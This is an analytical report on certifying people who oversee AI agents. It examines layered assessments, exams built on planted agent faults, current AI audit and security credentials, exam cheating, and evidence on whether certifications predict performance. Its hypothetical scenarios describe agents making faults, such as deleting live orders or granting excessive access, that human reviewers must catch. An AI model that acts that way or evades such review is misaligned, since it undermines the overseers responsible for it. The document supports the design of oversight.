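Verí proposes an assessment in four layers, with one for each domain:

| Layer | What it would measure | Proposed instrument | Main weakness for certification |
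|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Knowledge of AI | GLAT or a 12-question version of AICOS | No evidence that scores predict oversight |
| Checking claims | Habits of verification | Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, with a short practical task where performance matters | Candidates can give the answers that look best |
| Reliance | Whether people use AI thoughtfully or carelessly | Questionnaire after a realistic problem | Candidates describe their own behaviour |
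| Operational challenge | Control of permissions, changes, recovery and review | Practical task specific to the role | Nobody has yet built or validated it |

Verí also suggests that strength in one layer should not make up for a dangerous failure in another. For example, an operator who granted write access during a read-only task would fail despite a high knowledge score. This extends the idea of a gating item to the whole assessment, so that any serious safety lapse would mean automatic failure, while lesser errors would be marked in the ordinary way.

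The rule that candidates must meet every requirement makes sense for oversight, where one bad approval can undo a great deal of good work. But each added requirement also excludes some competent people. If competent candidates have a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of four independent requirements, only 66 per cent will meet all four. A requirement is worth adding only if it screens out people who would do harm, and there is no evidence that the questionnaires do. A certification body would do better to fail candidates automatically only on the practical task and use the questionnaires, if at all, to advise them on training.

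No one has tested the four layers together. Verí wants researchers to justify the pass marks, check that examiners score consistently, and count how many people wrongly pass or fail before anyone uses the assessment for important decisions. Interface advises postponing certification until better measures exist, for much the same reason.

### What a practical exam can prove

Suppose a certification body plants ten faults in a test agent's work and the retailer's engineer catches all ten. The engineer's true detection rate could still be well below 100 per cent, because someone who catches 80 per cent of such faults has an 11 per cent chance of catching all ten (0.8¹⁰).

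An engineer who detects faults at a rate *p* has a *p*ⁿ chance of catching all *n* faults in a test. With ten faults, *p*ⁿ = 0.05 when *p* is about 0.74, so the perfect score supports, with 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that the engineer catches more than about 74 per cent of such faults. To support a rate of 90 per cent, the engineer would have to catch 29 faults without a miss.

| Faults, all caught | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence | Chance that someone who catches 80% gets them all | Chance that someone who catches 95% gets them all | Chance that someone who catches 99% gets them all |
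|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 29 | 90% | 0.2% | 23% | 75% |
| 59 | 95% | Almost none | 5% | 55% |

An exam with 29 faults and no misses allowed reliably keeps out weak operators, but it also fails 77 per cent of those who catch 95 per cent of faults. Allowing one miss raises the number of faults needed to 46 if a pass is still to show that an operator catches at least 90 per cent, and about two-thirds of operators who catch 95 per cent would still fail. The certifying body has to choose between a long exam, a weaker claim and turning away many good operators.

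The calculation treats the faults as interchangeable, but an operator may be good at spotting deleted files and poor at spotting excessive permissions. If the 29 faults are divided evenly among four types, each type has about seven, and a perfect score on those seven supports a detection rate of only 65 per cent for that type. An operator could therefore pass overall despite a serious weakness, so it would be a better use of exam time to include more faults of the most dangerous types than to divide them evenly.

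The exam must also include sound actions, because a candidate who rejected everything would catch all 29 faults. By the same method, reviewing 59 sound actions without a false alarm would support the claim that a candidate's false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent.

Auditors are harder to certify this way because each exercise takes much longer. Finding a planted gap in a safety report might take half a day. A candidate who found the gap in all five of five reports would have shown only that their detection rate is above about 55 per cent. Certifying auditors may have to depend more on examiners' judgement of how candidates reason, and examiners will sometimes disagree.

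### Cost, realism and awareness of the test

A realistic fault rate makes the exam impractically long. If one action in a hundred is faulty, an exam with 29 faults needs 2,900 actions, which take about 24 hours at 30 seconds each. Raising the rate to one in ten cuts this to less than two and a half hours, but frequent faults may keep people unusually alert, as in the experiments. One compromise is to test recognition in a short session with many faults, and attention in a separate long session with a few faults near the end. The long session could not give a precise score for one person, but it could show whether operators as a group grow careless.

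An agent exam would also be costly to build and run. The certifying body would need a working test system, a believable history of requests and a supply of new faults, since people who have taken the exam can describe the old ones to others. Much of this cost is the same for fifty candidates as for five thousand, so a new certification with few candidates would be expensive per person.

The faults also have to resemble the ones agents make. A command to delete the whole customer database is easy to plant and notice. A refund rule that works for every order except those paid partly with a gift card is closer to what an engineer might miss. The body could take faults from recordings of real agents instead of inventing them, but the collection would include only faults that somebody had already found, so the hardest ones to detect would be missing. A high score would then overstate how many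 faults the operator catches at work.

Candidates also know they are sitting an exam, so they have even more reason to suspect a trap than the participants in the coding experiment. Morris and colleagues liken doing a task in training to practice rather than "live gameplay". A practical exam can show that an operator can catch a fault when looking for it. It can only partly test whether the operator keeps looking during ordinary work, for instance if examiners don't tell candidates which skill they are testing.

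After an operator passes the exam, an employer can continue testing them by planting faults in real work. The system would have to block each planted action even if the operator approved it, and operators should know that the practice exists, though not when to expect it. Planting three faults a month would test an operator on 30 in ten months, about as many as the long exam, while they worked at their normal pace and workload. If several employers shared these results with the certification body, it could check whether people with higher exam scores also catch more faults at work.

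## What current certifications in AI oversight and AI audit examine

Certification bodies already offer AI credentials, although there is no validated test of agent oversight. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems, certifies people in AI audit, AI security management and AI risk, and is trying out a fourth credential, in AI governance. CompTIA and GIAC, which certify cybersecurity workers, have launched AI exams, and ISC2, which runs the best-known senior security certification, plans one for early 2027. These organisations designed the credentials for established professions such as audit and security, so they may not suit an engineer who supervises a coding agent.

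### Entry requirements and pass marks

ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) is the closest match to the auditor's role, and its Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is for people who run security departments. *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) compares them with two exams that have a practical element, CompTIA's SecAI+ and GIAC's AI Platform Security (GAIPS). The length and pass mark for the AAISM exam come from *Understanding the AAISM Exam*, a guide by the training company Destination Certification.

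| Credential | Intended for | Entry requirement | Exam | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA | IT auditors and advisers | An approved audit or accounting credential | 90 multiple-choice questions in 150 minutes | 450 on a scale from 200 to 800 |
| AAISM | Security managers | CISM or CISSP, two senior security certifications | 90 questions in 150 minutes | 450 on a scale from 200 to 800 |
| SecAI+ | People who secure AI systems or use AI in security work | None, though CompTIA recommends three to four years in IT | Up to 60 questions in 60 minutes, some performance-based | 600 on a scale from 100 to 900 |
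| GAIPS | Security and AI engineers, and auditors | None listed | 54 questions in two hours, some hands-on | 65 per cent |

The entry requirement is an important part of what AAIA certifies. Candidates need either CISA, ISACA's qualification for information systems auditors, or an accounting or internal audit credential combined with a role in IT audit or advice. The exam can therefore concentrate on AI and leave most of the testing of audit skill to the earlier credential. Since 2025, ISACA has also accepted accounting credentials from Britain, Canada, Japan, Nigeria and elsewhere. A researcher who is excellent at making models misbehave but holds none of these credentials still cannot get the certification. In Desai's terms, AAIA serves assurance professionals rather than technical evaluators.

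The pass mark is a poor guide to how much a successful candidate knows. ISACA converts the number of correct answers to the 200-to-800 scale so that scores from different versions of the exam are comparable, and an outsider can't work out how many correct answers the pass mark of 450 represents. Wrong answers carry no penalty, and a candidate who guessed on all 90 four-option questions would get 22 or 23 right on average.

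Only the total score determines whether a candidate passes, so someone who does badly on the roughly 19 of 90 questions about audit tools and techniques can make up the marks elsewhere. ISACA reports results for each topic area for information only. In the same guide, it describes a score of 450 as "the minimum standard of knowledge" and tells candidates that certification proves to employers "you have what it takes to add value". The exam can support the claim about knowledge much better than the claim about adding value.

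### How much of the work the exams cover

ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives 33 per cent of the exam to governance and risk, 46 per cent to AI operations and 21 per cent to audit tools and techniques. It lists 23 tasks, 21 of which begin with "evaluate". Agents do not appear in the outline. The nearest topic is the supervision of AI solutions, one of seven under operations. ISACA does not publish weights for individual topics, but if those seven were weighted equally, supervision would account for about six questions.

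The AAISM exam is 31 per cent governance, 31 per cent risk management and 38 per cent technologies and controls. One of the 22 tasks ISACA lists for it is "risk-based human oversight of AI inputs/outputs", again with no mention of agents. That wording, like Article 14 of the AI Act, suits systems that produce output for a person to read better than systems that act. Questions under either outline could still cover agents, so the share of each exam devoted to them is unknown.

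ISACA's fourth credential, listed as Advanced in AI Governance (ISACA, 2026), is in a trial phase. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports a launch planned for early 2027 and quotes ISACA's chief strategist, Chris Dimitriadis, describing the credential as an "umbrella" over professions from security to audit and risk. A credential that broad is more likely to test whether people can discuss AI policy with each other than whether they can supervise a particular agent. Korinchak recommends the AIGP, from the privacy association IAPP, to a similar audience of governance, privacy and audit staff.

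GIAC's AI Penetration Tester certification is due on general sale in February 2027. It is for people who attack AI applications and agents to find their weaknesses, which is an auditor's skill more than an operator's.

The table below compares the tasks of operators and auditors with the content of AAIA, AAISM and GAIPS. The matches are approximate because a topic heading can cover easy or hard questions.

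| Task | Closest exam content | Form of test |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: set permissions | Evaluating an organisation's identity and access management (AAIA) | Questions |
| Operator: plan the task | No close match | Apparently none |
| Operator: approve actions | No close match; AAISM covers oversight of inputs and outputs | Apparently none |
| Operator: monitor and stop | Monitoring security metrics and containing incidents (AAISM) | Questions |
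| Operator: review results | Oversight of outputs (AAISM) | Questions |
| Operator: repair damage | Incident recovery and disaster planning (AAISM) | Questions |
| Auditor: secure evidence | Evidence collection (AAIA) | Questions |
| Auditor: test safeguards | Effectiveness of controls (AAIA); AI platform security (GAIPS) | Questions in AAIA; probably some hands-on tasks in GAIPS |
| Auditor: search records | Sampling and the quality of audit data (AAIA) | Questions |
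| Auditor: assess the argument | No close match | Indirect at best |
| Auditor: report findings | Audit outputs and reports (AAIA) | Questions |

The exams have no close match for the operator's most distinctive tasks, which are planning an agent's work and approving its actions. Where they touch on operators' work, they approach it from a manager's position. For example, an AAISM candidate should know how to establish a process for containing an incident, whereas the retailer's engineer needs to recognise within a minute or two that the agent is deleting live orders and then stop it.

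Current certifications serve auditors better, but they test mainly through questions. Candidates could be asked in a multiple-choice question whether an auditor should confirm that records are complete before sampling them, and nearly all would answer correctly. Noticing that a particular set of records is incomplete is harder, because nobody has suggested the possibility. Anthropic at first failed to notice that its set of 141,000 transcripts was incomplete.

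The practical exams resemble the work more closely, but they are short. SecAI+ allows an average of one minute per question and GAIPS a little over two. Tasks of that length can test whether someone can configure a control or find a weakness, but not whether an operator stays attentive through a long session.

### What the issuers know about their own exams

ISC2 has disclosed the most about how it is building an exam. According to Poireault (2026), in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*, 10,000 volunteers contributed to its job task analysis surveys, and ISC2 sought another 3,000 to sit a pilot exam in December 2026. The exam has six areas:

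- AI concepts and security fundamentals
- governance, ethics, risk and compliance
- data management, privacy and model security
- secure architecture, engineering and access management
- secure operations and incident response
- threats, testing and the management of AI systems over their lifetime

A survey of 10,000 people is large enough to describe AI security work in general, but it may give a poor picture of agent supervision. Suppose 500 of them supervise agents every day and rate "approve or reject an agent's action" as frequent and important. If the other 9,500 rarely do it, the average rating will be low, and a panel choosing topics by average rating would leave the task out. ISC2 could avoid this by separately publishing the ratings from people who supervise agents.

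ISC2's chief operating officer, Casey Marks, expects the pilot to help evaluate whether the exam measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly". With 3,000 candidates, ISC2 can estimate how consistent the scores are, discard faulty questions and check whether some groups find certain questions unexpectedly hard. It can't learn from exam answers alone whether high scorers do the job better. It would have little time to find out before the certification goes on sale, which its chief executive, Scott Beale, thinks could happen as early as January.

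As a small addition to the pilot, ISC2 could ask 200 of the volunteers to supervise a test agent with deliberately planted faults, then compare their performance with their exam scores. If the study found a correlation of .30, the true value would probably be between about .17 and .42. That would be far better evidence than any of the issuers appears to have published for an AI credential. There is separate evidence on whether older cybersecurity certifications predict performance.

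ISC2 also requires experience, which could make up for some of what an exam misses. Candidates need four years of paid work in cybersecurity or an AI-related field, including two in cybersecurity and one in at least two of the exam's areas. But any one of six other ISC2 credentials, including the widely held CISSP, satisfies the whole requirement, so someone who earned a CISSP before AI agents existed could qualify without any work experience in AI.

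ISACA has provided less detail about its evidence. ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management* describes the AAISM topics as "globally validated", and a published list of tasks suggests that someone analysed the job, but the list does not show how many practitioners took part or how much they agreed. In the 2025 candidate guide for AAIA, ISACA reports accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 for four of its older certifications but not for AAIA. The certification was new that year, so the omission is not a sign of failure, but employers should not assume that the accreditation of ISACA's other exams extends to this one.

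### The age of a pass

AAIA holders renew by studying, without resitting the exam. According to ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?*, they must complete at least ten hours of AI-related professional education a year and 30 over three years, pay an annual fee, and keep the credential they used to qualify active. Conference sessions can count towards such requirements, and a holder could easily complete the hours without ever watching an agent work. *Inside ISACA's race to help its members stay current* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that AI came up in almost every session at ISACA's European conference in October, and that the association is updating its certifications and training faster.

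The certification date can also be misleading, because candidates have five years after passing the exam to apply for AAIA. Under ISACA's (2026) rules for 2027, the first reporting period begins on 1 January of the year after certification. Someone who passed in March 2027 and applied in March 2032 would therefore hold a new certification based on a five-year-old exam, and would not owe the first ten hours until the end of 2033. Most people presumably apply at once, since they gain nothing by waiting. An employer who checks only that a certification is active won't find the exceptions, but can easily ask for the exam date.

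ISC2 (2026) has mapped AI content across more than 50 subject areas and 200 tasks in its existing certifications, and since September its entry-level exam has included AI in all five of its areas. People who passed that exam before the change may therefore have been tested on much less AI content than people who passed it afterward, though both hold the same credential.

### Cheating with AI and the meaning of a pass

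Language models can easily answer multiple-choice exams on published material. A dishonest candidate who once needed an accomplice who knew the subject can now use a chatbot on a phone, if they can get the question to it and read the reply.

ISACA lets many candidates sit AAIA at home while a supervisor watches through a webcam. Most of its rules are meant to block outside help. Candidates scan the room, then hold up a mirror or phone so that the supervisor can see the screen, the keyboard and the camera's blind spots. Those who use a phone must then put it out of reach. Candidates may not use smart glasses, earbuds, a second monitor or notepaper, and they may not read questions aloud or move their lips while reading. These measures make cheating harder, but the supervisor can catch only what the camera shows.

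ISACA requires candidates in India, mainland China and Hong Kong to take the exam at a test centre, but gives no reason. Concern about cheating could explain the rule, but so could legal or technical problems. Test centres are the obvious remedy for remote cheating because staff control the room and the computer, but they burden candidates who live far away or cannot easily travel.

Even a modest amount of cheating changes what an employer can infer from a pass. In a hypothetical group of 100 candidates, 60 are competent; 90 per cent of the competent candidates and 20 per cent of the others pass the exam.

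| | Competent people who pass | Incompetent people who pass | Share of passes held by competent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| Ten of the 40 incompetent candidates cheat successfully | 54 | 16 | 77% |

In an invented example, if ten in every hundred candidates cheat, the share of certificate holders who are unqualified rises from 13 to 23 per cent. Issuers can't observe the real figures, because they can't tell a successful cheat from any other candidate who passes. Pass rates aren't much help either, because the rise in this example, from 62 to 70 per cent, could also have come from better preparation.

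Resits weaken the inference further. ISACA allows four attempts in twelve months, with waits of 30, 90 and 90 days between them. Some candidates who pass on a later attempt will have learned enough to deserve it, but others will only have become familiar with the style of question.

Language models also make passing an exam less valuable, even when the candidate didn't cheat. An operator can ask a model at work to define model drift or list the stages of an AI audit, so employers have less need for people who have memorised these things. Operators still need some knowledge of their own, because an engineer who has to ask a second AI system whether each command is dangerous is no longer an independent check. Exams would be more useful if they concentrated on what an operator must recognise without help.

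Practical tasks make cheating with a chatbot harder, because a changing screen is awkward to describe, but a candidate can still use one to find out what to type. An employer who doubts a certificate could have the applicant work with a test agent for half an hour in the employer's own office. This would also test some of what the exam left out, such as whether the applicant reads a plan before approving it.

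### The issuers' case and their interests

The issuers' best argument is that employers lack a shared description of the work. In *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026), Beale says a bank and a hospital still describe the same jobs very differently. To help with this, ISC2 announced a Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition in October 2026, which aims to bring together employers, personnel managers, standards bodies and governments. The coalition plans toolkits to help employers describe, fill and organise jobs that combine AI and security, but it will not write standards. The first toolkit is due by spring 2027, and a trial is planned at some companies.

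A common vocabulary would help the retailer, which may not know whether to advertise for an AI engineer, a security analyst or something else. It could say that the job includes setting an agent's permissions and restoring data, and applicants could judge whether they have done either. The toolkits could provide that vocabulary without anyone taking an exam, and ISC2 expects to make them available to non-members.

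A shared exam can give employers a baseline for hiring. ISC2's *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026) promises a benchmark that organisations can rely on to identify expertise in AI security. For a small company with nobody able to interview an AI auditor, even an imperfect test of knowledge may be better evidence than a candidate's own claims on a CV. AAIA gives some assurance that an auditor has studied AI governance, data and controls. That seems adequate for this limited purpose, provided the employer doesn't treat the certification as proof that the auditor can test an agent's safeguards.

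The credentials lose this advantage if there are too many for employers to tell apart. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) quotes Beale saying that members and industry wanted ISC2's certification, but it also points to a report of employers warning job seekers against a certification "alphabet soup". ISACA alone will have four AI credentials once the governance one launches.

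Every issuer also earns money or influence from a new credential. ISACA's published prices for non-members are $599 for the AAIA exam, $50 to apply and $35 a year to stay certified, or about $750 over three years. ISACA also sells a review manual, an online course, a workshop and a database of more than 200 practice questions. These sales raise the concern about impartiality in the draft of ISO/IEC 17024. GIAC's AI exams are likewise tied to courses from its affiliate, the SANS Institute.

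Their research can serve the same interest. Sims reports in *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk certification for practitioners* that ISACA launched its risk credential alongside its own survey, in which 59 per cent of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. If the figure is right, the gap is serious, but it lies as much in the organisation's knowledge as in anyone's skills. The retailer could close it in an afternoon by halting the coding agent and timing how long it takes.

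ISC2 has the more delicate conflict of interest, because it is convening the employers who will describe these jobs while building an exam for the people who want them. Beale says openly that the certification will help define some of the new roles, and that ISC2 does not claim to have the only solution. The first toolkits will be a fair test of its neutrality. A model job advertisement that lists tasks would help any qualified applicant. If it instead required ISC2's certification, a voluntary exam would become a condition of employment before anyone knows whether the people who pass it are better overseers.

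## Whether cybersecurity certifications predict performance

The AI credentials are too new for anyone to know how well their holders do the job over several years. Cybersecurity has older certifications, and three of the best-known ones test people in different ways. CompTIA's Security+ is a common first certification that combines multiple-choice questions with short practical tasks. ISC2's CISSP, launched around 1994, is an exam for people with five years' experience. OffSec's OSCP is for people who test security by attacking systems, and has no multiple-choice part. OSCP candidates get up to 23 hours and 45 minutes on a simulated network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *You're Hired! The Truth About Certifications in Cybersecurity Careers*.

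If cybersecurity certifications predicted performance, employers would have some reason to expect that a well-made exam for overseers would too. But most of the research covers opinions of certifications or what employers pay for them, and very little of it observes people at work.

### What holders and managers report

ISC2's *The Value of Cybersecurity Certifications* (2026) reports a survey of 1,533 cybersecurity professionals in six countries. Sixty-seven per cent said that certifications not tied to one company's products had been very impactful on their careers, and 68 per cent said the same of hands-on experience. Everyone surveyed held at least one such certification, so the results leave out people who had never taken an exam or had failed every one. Among those in work, 91 per cent had managerial roles. ISC2 acknowledges that the results do not represent the profession as a whole.

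The survey finding that comes closest to measuring performance may be a misprint. In the text of the report, 69 per cent of respondents said certifications had improved their ability to "complete roles or projects", but the chart's wording is "compete for roles or projects". The chart's version fits better with the items around it, which are about pay, promotion and credibility. None of the ten outcomes in the chart is job performance, but ISC2's online summary lists "job performance" among the improvements that respondents reported.

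Security leaders were less enthusiastic in an older survey by Immersive Labs, a company that sells practical cybersecurity training. According to an article on NIST's website, almost all of the organisations encouraged certifications, but only 32 per cent of the more than 570 leaders called them effective at mitigating threats. ISC2 sells certifications and Immersive Labs sells an alternative, and each got a result that suited its business. The question was also hard to answer, since a manager rarely knows whether an attack failed because of something an analyst had learned for an exam.

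In *Efficacy of Incident Response Certification in the Workforce*, Jarocki (2021) surveyed managers and other staff about certifications for incident responders, whose work resembles an operator's because they contain attacks in progress. Respondents rated their preference for certified candidates from one (no preference) to five (a very strong preference). Managers averaged 3.1 and other staff 2.4. Most respondents thought certifications verified knowledge, but only 26 per cent thought they verified the ability to do the job. Managers valued certifications more for narrowing the field of candidates, breaking ties and giving colleagues a shared vocabulary than as evidence of ability.

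These employers' training practices are more informative than their opinions. Of 62 respondents, 55 said that new responders received the same training whether or not they were certified. An employer who trusted a certification as proof of competence would presumably let certified hires skip some of that training. But some of it covers the organisation's own systems, which no outside exam could test. The retailer would likewise have to teach a certified operator how its order database works.

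### Why demand and pay prove little

Employers certainly ask for certifications. Ullah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?*, analysed 12,161 job advertisements from June and July 2022 and found that 50.2 per cent expected one. In most cases, the advertisements named the same certifications whatever the role. Those for security testers mentioned CISSP 136 times and OSCP only 81 times, although OSCP is the one that has candidates attack a network. (The paper's overall totals for each certification are unusable because they repeat its totals for skills, but the breakdown by role is separate.)

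Demand for certifications also varies between occupations. *The Role of Professional Certifications in Computer Occupations* examined American job listings from March 2019 to February 2020. One of the 15 most popular certifications appeared in 95 per cent of listings for information security analysts, but in under 3 per cent of those for software developers. The first figure is too high, because a listing that accepted any of several certifications was counted several times, but the gap is still very large. Software development also takes skill, so the gap probably has more to do with custom and regulation than with how well exams can test the skills each job needs. According to the article, even a certification with a good exam is worth almost nothing to its holder if employers have not heard of it.

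Employers' demand for certifications can also sustain itself, because a company that hires only certified people never learns how uncertified applicants would have performed. David Gadd, who runs a cybersecurity recruitment agency, told Infosecurity Magazine that companies use software to search applications for named certifications. An applicant who has the five years' experience that CISSP requires, but not CISSP itself, may be rejected before a person reads the application, even at a company that complains of a skills shortage.

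Certified people also earn more. A 2018 information sheet from NIST gives pay premiums of 10 per cent for certifications such as Security+, 26 per cent for those such as CISSP, and at least 45 per cent for those such as CISM, ISACA's certification for security managers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certifications in the field of cyber security* cites a premium of up to 15 per cent for certified people in general. Better work by certified people is one possible explanation for the higher pay, but at least three others fit the same figures.

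Experience is one possible explanation for the CISSP pay premium. If pay rises by 4 per cent for each year in the field, people with five more years than their colleagues will earn about 22 per cent more (1.04⁵ ≈ 1.22), which would account for most of the premium even if the exam had no effect. The CISM premium is even weaker evidence that certification matters, because CISM is a certificate for managers, who earn more than the people they manage with or without it.

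Selection may also partly explain why certified people earn more. Ambitious and capable people may be more likely to seek certification, and they would probably have earned more without it. Researchers can compare people of the same age, job and experience, but they rarely have a measure of ambition.

The remaining explanation is signalling, in which a certificate lets employers infer something about its holder that they cannot easily observe. For example, an exam might cover material that nobody uses at work. Capable people need 100 hours of study to pass it, less capable people need 300, and passing brings a pay rise that people consider worth 200 hours of study. Only the capable people would take the exam. Employers would find that certified staff do better work and would keep paying them more, even though the exam tested no skill the job requires and preparing for it taught nothing useful.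 Something like this may happen in practice, since the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that some employers treat certification as a sign of commitment to the field.

A certification can therefore predict performance without measuring skill. Such a certification may help a retailer choose between two applicants, but its predictive value is a poor basis for making it compulsory. If everyone needed the certificate to work, less capable people would also put in the 300 hours, and passing would no longer distinguish them from more capable people.

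### Matching exam content to the job

Some researchers have matched the topics of exams such as CISSP to entries in the NICE framework, the US government's catalogue of cybersecurity roles and their associated tasks, knowledge and skills. Such comparisons are evidence of content validity, the extent to which an exam covers what the job involves. They can expose a gap, such as an exam for incident responders with nothing on networks, but they cannot show that people who pass do the job well.

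The framework describes incident responders as handling attacks in real time, which includes tracking intruders and repairing systems directly. An exam that asked candidates to put the steps of a response in order would match this description, and so would one that had them contain a simulated attack. Comparing exams with the framework also misses qualities that the framework leaves out, such as critical thinking and enthusiasm, which Jarocki's respondents often named as qualities of a good responder.

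### How people perform on observed tasks

Better evidence would come from giving certified and uncertified people the same work and comparing the results. Such published comparisons are hard to find in cybersecurity. The closest experiment is *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018), which compared people by education and experience instead of certification. The participants were 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students specialising in security and 19 security professionals, who typically had about six years' experience.

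After attending the same introductory seminar, participants had 90 minutes to rate the severity of 30 software flaws with a standard scoring system. People with a background in security matched the official ratings more closely than those without, but the professionals had no clear advantage over the security students. A person's mix of skills seemed to matter more than their years of experience.

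Nobody had used this version of the scoring system before, so the professionals may have had little chance to use what they knew. They had also signed up for a training course on it, which would have left out people who felt confident without one. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about experience requirements such as those for CISSP and ISC2's planned AI certification. Operators of AI agents often face unfamiliar tasks, and years in the field do not guarantee better judgement on them.

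*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the most realistic evidence. Penetration testers look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. Ten professionals each spent up to ten hours attacking a university network of about 8,000 machines, and the researchers scored the weaknesses each person found by severity and technical difficulty. The study was meant to compare people with AI agents, one of which outscored nine of the ten professionals, but an appendix also lists the participants' certifications, including OSCP and others beginning with "OS", which are awarded by OffSec.

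| Place among the ten | Total score | Certifications listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111.4 | OSEP, OSWA, OSWP |
| 2 | 90.0 | None |
| 3 | 85.8 | GCIP, GICSP, GWAPT |
| 4 | 68.4 | OSCP, CBBH, CPTS |
| 5 | 65.0 | OSCP |
| 6 | 53.0 | CRTO |
| 7 | 48.0 | OSWE, AWS Security Specialty |
| 8 | 39.0 | CRTO |
| 9 | 26.4 | OSCP |
| 10 | 25.4 | OSCP, Pentest+ |

The four people listed with OSCP averaged 46 points and the other six averaged 71. If the certification had nothing to do with performance, four people picked at random from the ten would place this low or lower as a group about 13 per cent of the time, so the gap doesn't show that OSCP holders are worse at the job.

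The list may also be incomplete, because the entries for the people in first and third place end with a comma. If both also held OSCP, OSCP holders would average 64 points and the others 58, which would reverse the result. The entry for the person in second place is blank, which could mean that they had no certifications or did not answer.

Recruitment could also have distorted the comparison. The researchers chose the ten participants partly by using a questionnaire about applicants' certifications and the flaws they had discovered in published software. If applicants without a well-known certification needed an impressive record of discoveries to get in, the uncertified participants would be unusually good. The person who placed first also had a head start, because they had studied the network from outside before the official work began.

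OSCP does not guarantee a high score, since its listed holders ranged from 25 to 68 points on the same network. But a sample of ten people is too small to show whether holders do better or worse than non-holders on average, and Lin and colleagues say it was too small for hypothesis tests. A study would need about 64 holders and 64 non-holders to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate difference (half a standard deviation).

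In the same appendix, Lin and colleagues call certifications "reliable competence indicators" because employers prefer certified candidates and pay them more. Neither fact establishes competence, for the reasons above. Their recordings of people at work are more useful, and show that the best performers combined automated scans with their own thorough checks, while weaker ones relied on the tools without validating the results. An exam could test whether candidates validate a tool's results, which operators of AI agents also need to do.

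### Multiple-choice and practical exams

Practitioners tend to think practical exams are better. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Knowles, Such and colleagues) reviewed 74 cybersecurity qualifications as they stood in March 2015. Sixty required a multiple-choice exam, and about half of the 74 used nothing else. Twenty-one had a practical exam in a simulated environment, mostly for penetration testers, and only OffSec's five, including OSCP, used no other kind of assessment.

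Knowles and colleagues then surveyed 153 people in the industry. Only 15 per cent of those who rated multiple-choice exams called them very good or excellent at assessing competence, compared with 46 per cent for both practical exams and reviews of a candidate's work history. Fewer people rated practical exams than multiple-choice exams, perhaps because many had never taken a practical exam. The researchers collected opinions because they had no data on how well each method worked.

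Respondents most often chose an oral exam with a review of work history as the combination that gave the best value for money. None of the 74 qualifications used that combination. It might suit auditors of AI agents, because an examiner could ask a candidate to defend a finding and then question its weak points, as an unhappy client would.

In the review, "practical" also covers very different exams, from Security+ tasks that take a few minutes to OffSec exams that last up to 72 hours. An employer should therefore ask what candidates had to do and for how long.

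Issuers' own arguments for practical exams do not settle whether certifications predict performance. GIAC's *The Critical Role of Reliability in Cybersecurity Practical Exams* (2024) defends the exams as reliable, but explains reliability as whether a test does "actually measure the thing it purports to measure". That is the definition of validity. Reliability means that scores are consistent, which does not guarantee that a test is valid. ISACA's *Hacking the Experience Requirement* is more balanced. It says that multiple-choice questions cannot measure some kinds of problem-solving and that reading ability affects the results, but also that practical tests are not appropriate for everything.

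A fair comparison would give the same people both kinds of exam and then measure their work separately. No such study of CISSP, Security+ or OSCP appears to have been published. The case for practical exams in AI oversight therefore rests on their resemblance to the job. That is a sensible reason to prefer them, but it doesn't show how much better they predict performance or whether the improvement justifies the cost.

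### The US Defense Department's mandate

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 8570 in 2004. The directive and the manual that followed required military personnel, civilian employees and contractors in information security jobs to hold a commercial certification from a list approved for the type and level of their job. Security+ was enough for many mid-level technical posts, and CISSP qualified people for senior ones. According to *The Role of Professional Certifications in Computer Occupations*, the aim was to have people of verified competence managing security controls and making decisions about risk.

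A mandate of this size raises demand for the approved certifications whether or not their holders do better work. Some of the job advertisements and pay premiums described above may therefore reflect the department's rules, because a contractor that needs certified staff to keep its contract will pay for them. The mandate also makes the certificate a weaker signal, because people get it to meet the requirement.

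The department could have tested whether certification improved security by comparing units that certified their staff early with similar units that did so later, and counting failed inspections and successful attacks in each. Researchers have made similar comparisons using rule changes for accountants and financial professionals. The comparison would have been imperfect, because well-run units may comply sooner and also have fewer incidents. No known public evaluation links the mandate to better work or fewer breaches.

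In July 2021, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense Recruitment and Retention* found a more basic problem in the civilian cyber workforce. A 2015 law required the department to label each civilian cybersecurity job with a code for the work it involved. FedScoop's *Job-coding issues may hinder DOD's cyber workforce recruitment, IG says* reports that parts of the department had applied the codes inconsistently or inaccurately, so the department might not know how many cyber workers it had or what skills they had. The department agreed to finish the coding by the end of 2021, and the Office of Inspector General says it was also building a dashboard of filled and unfilled posts.

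The audit covered recruitment and retention, so it is not evidence that certification failed. But an employer that doesn't know who does which job cannot tell whether certified people do it better. A company with hundreds of AI agents could easily have the same problem if it has no list of who supervises each one.

The department has since replaced Directive 8570 with the 8140 series, whose main manual on qualifications dates from 2023. Requirements now depend on a person's work role and level of proficiency. People can meet the basic knowledge requirement through education, training or certification, depending on the role. They must then show on the job that they can do the work in their own environment. This addresses a weakness of the old rules, which could let one broad certification qualify people for jobs with little in common, on systems they had never seen.

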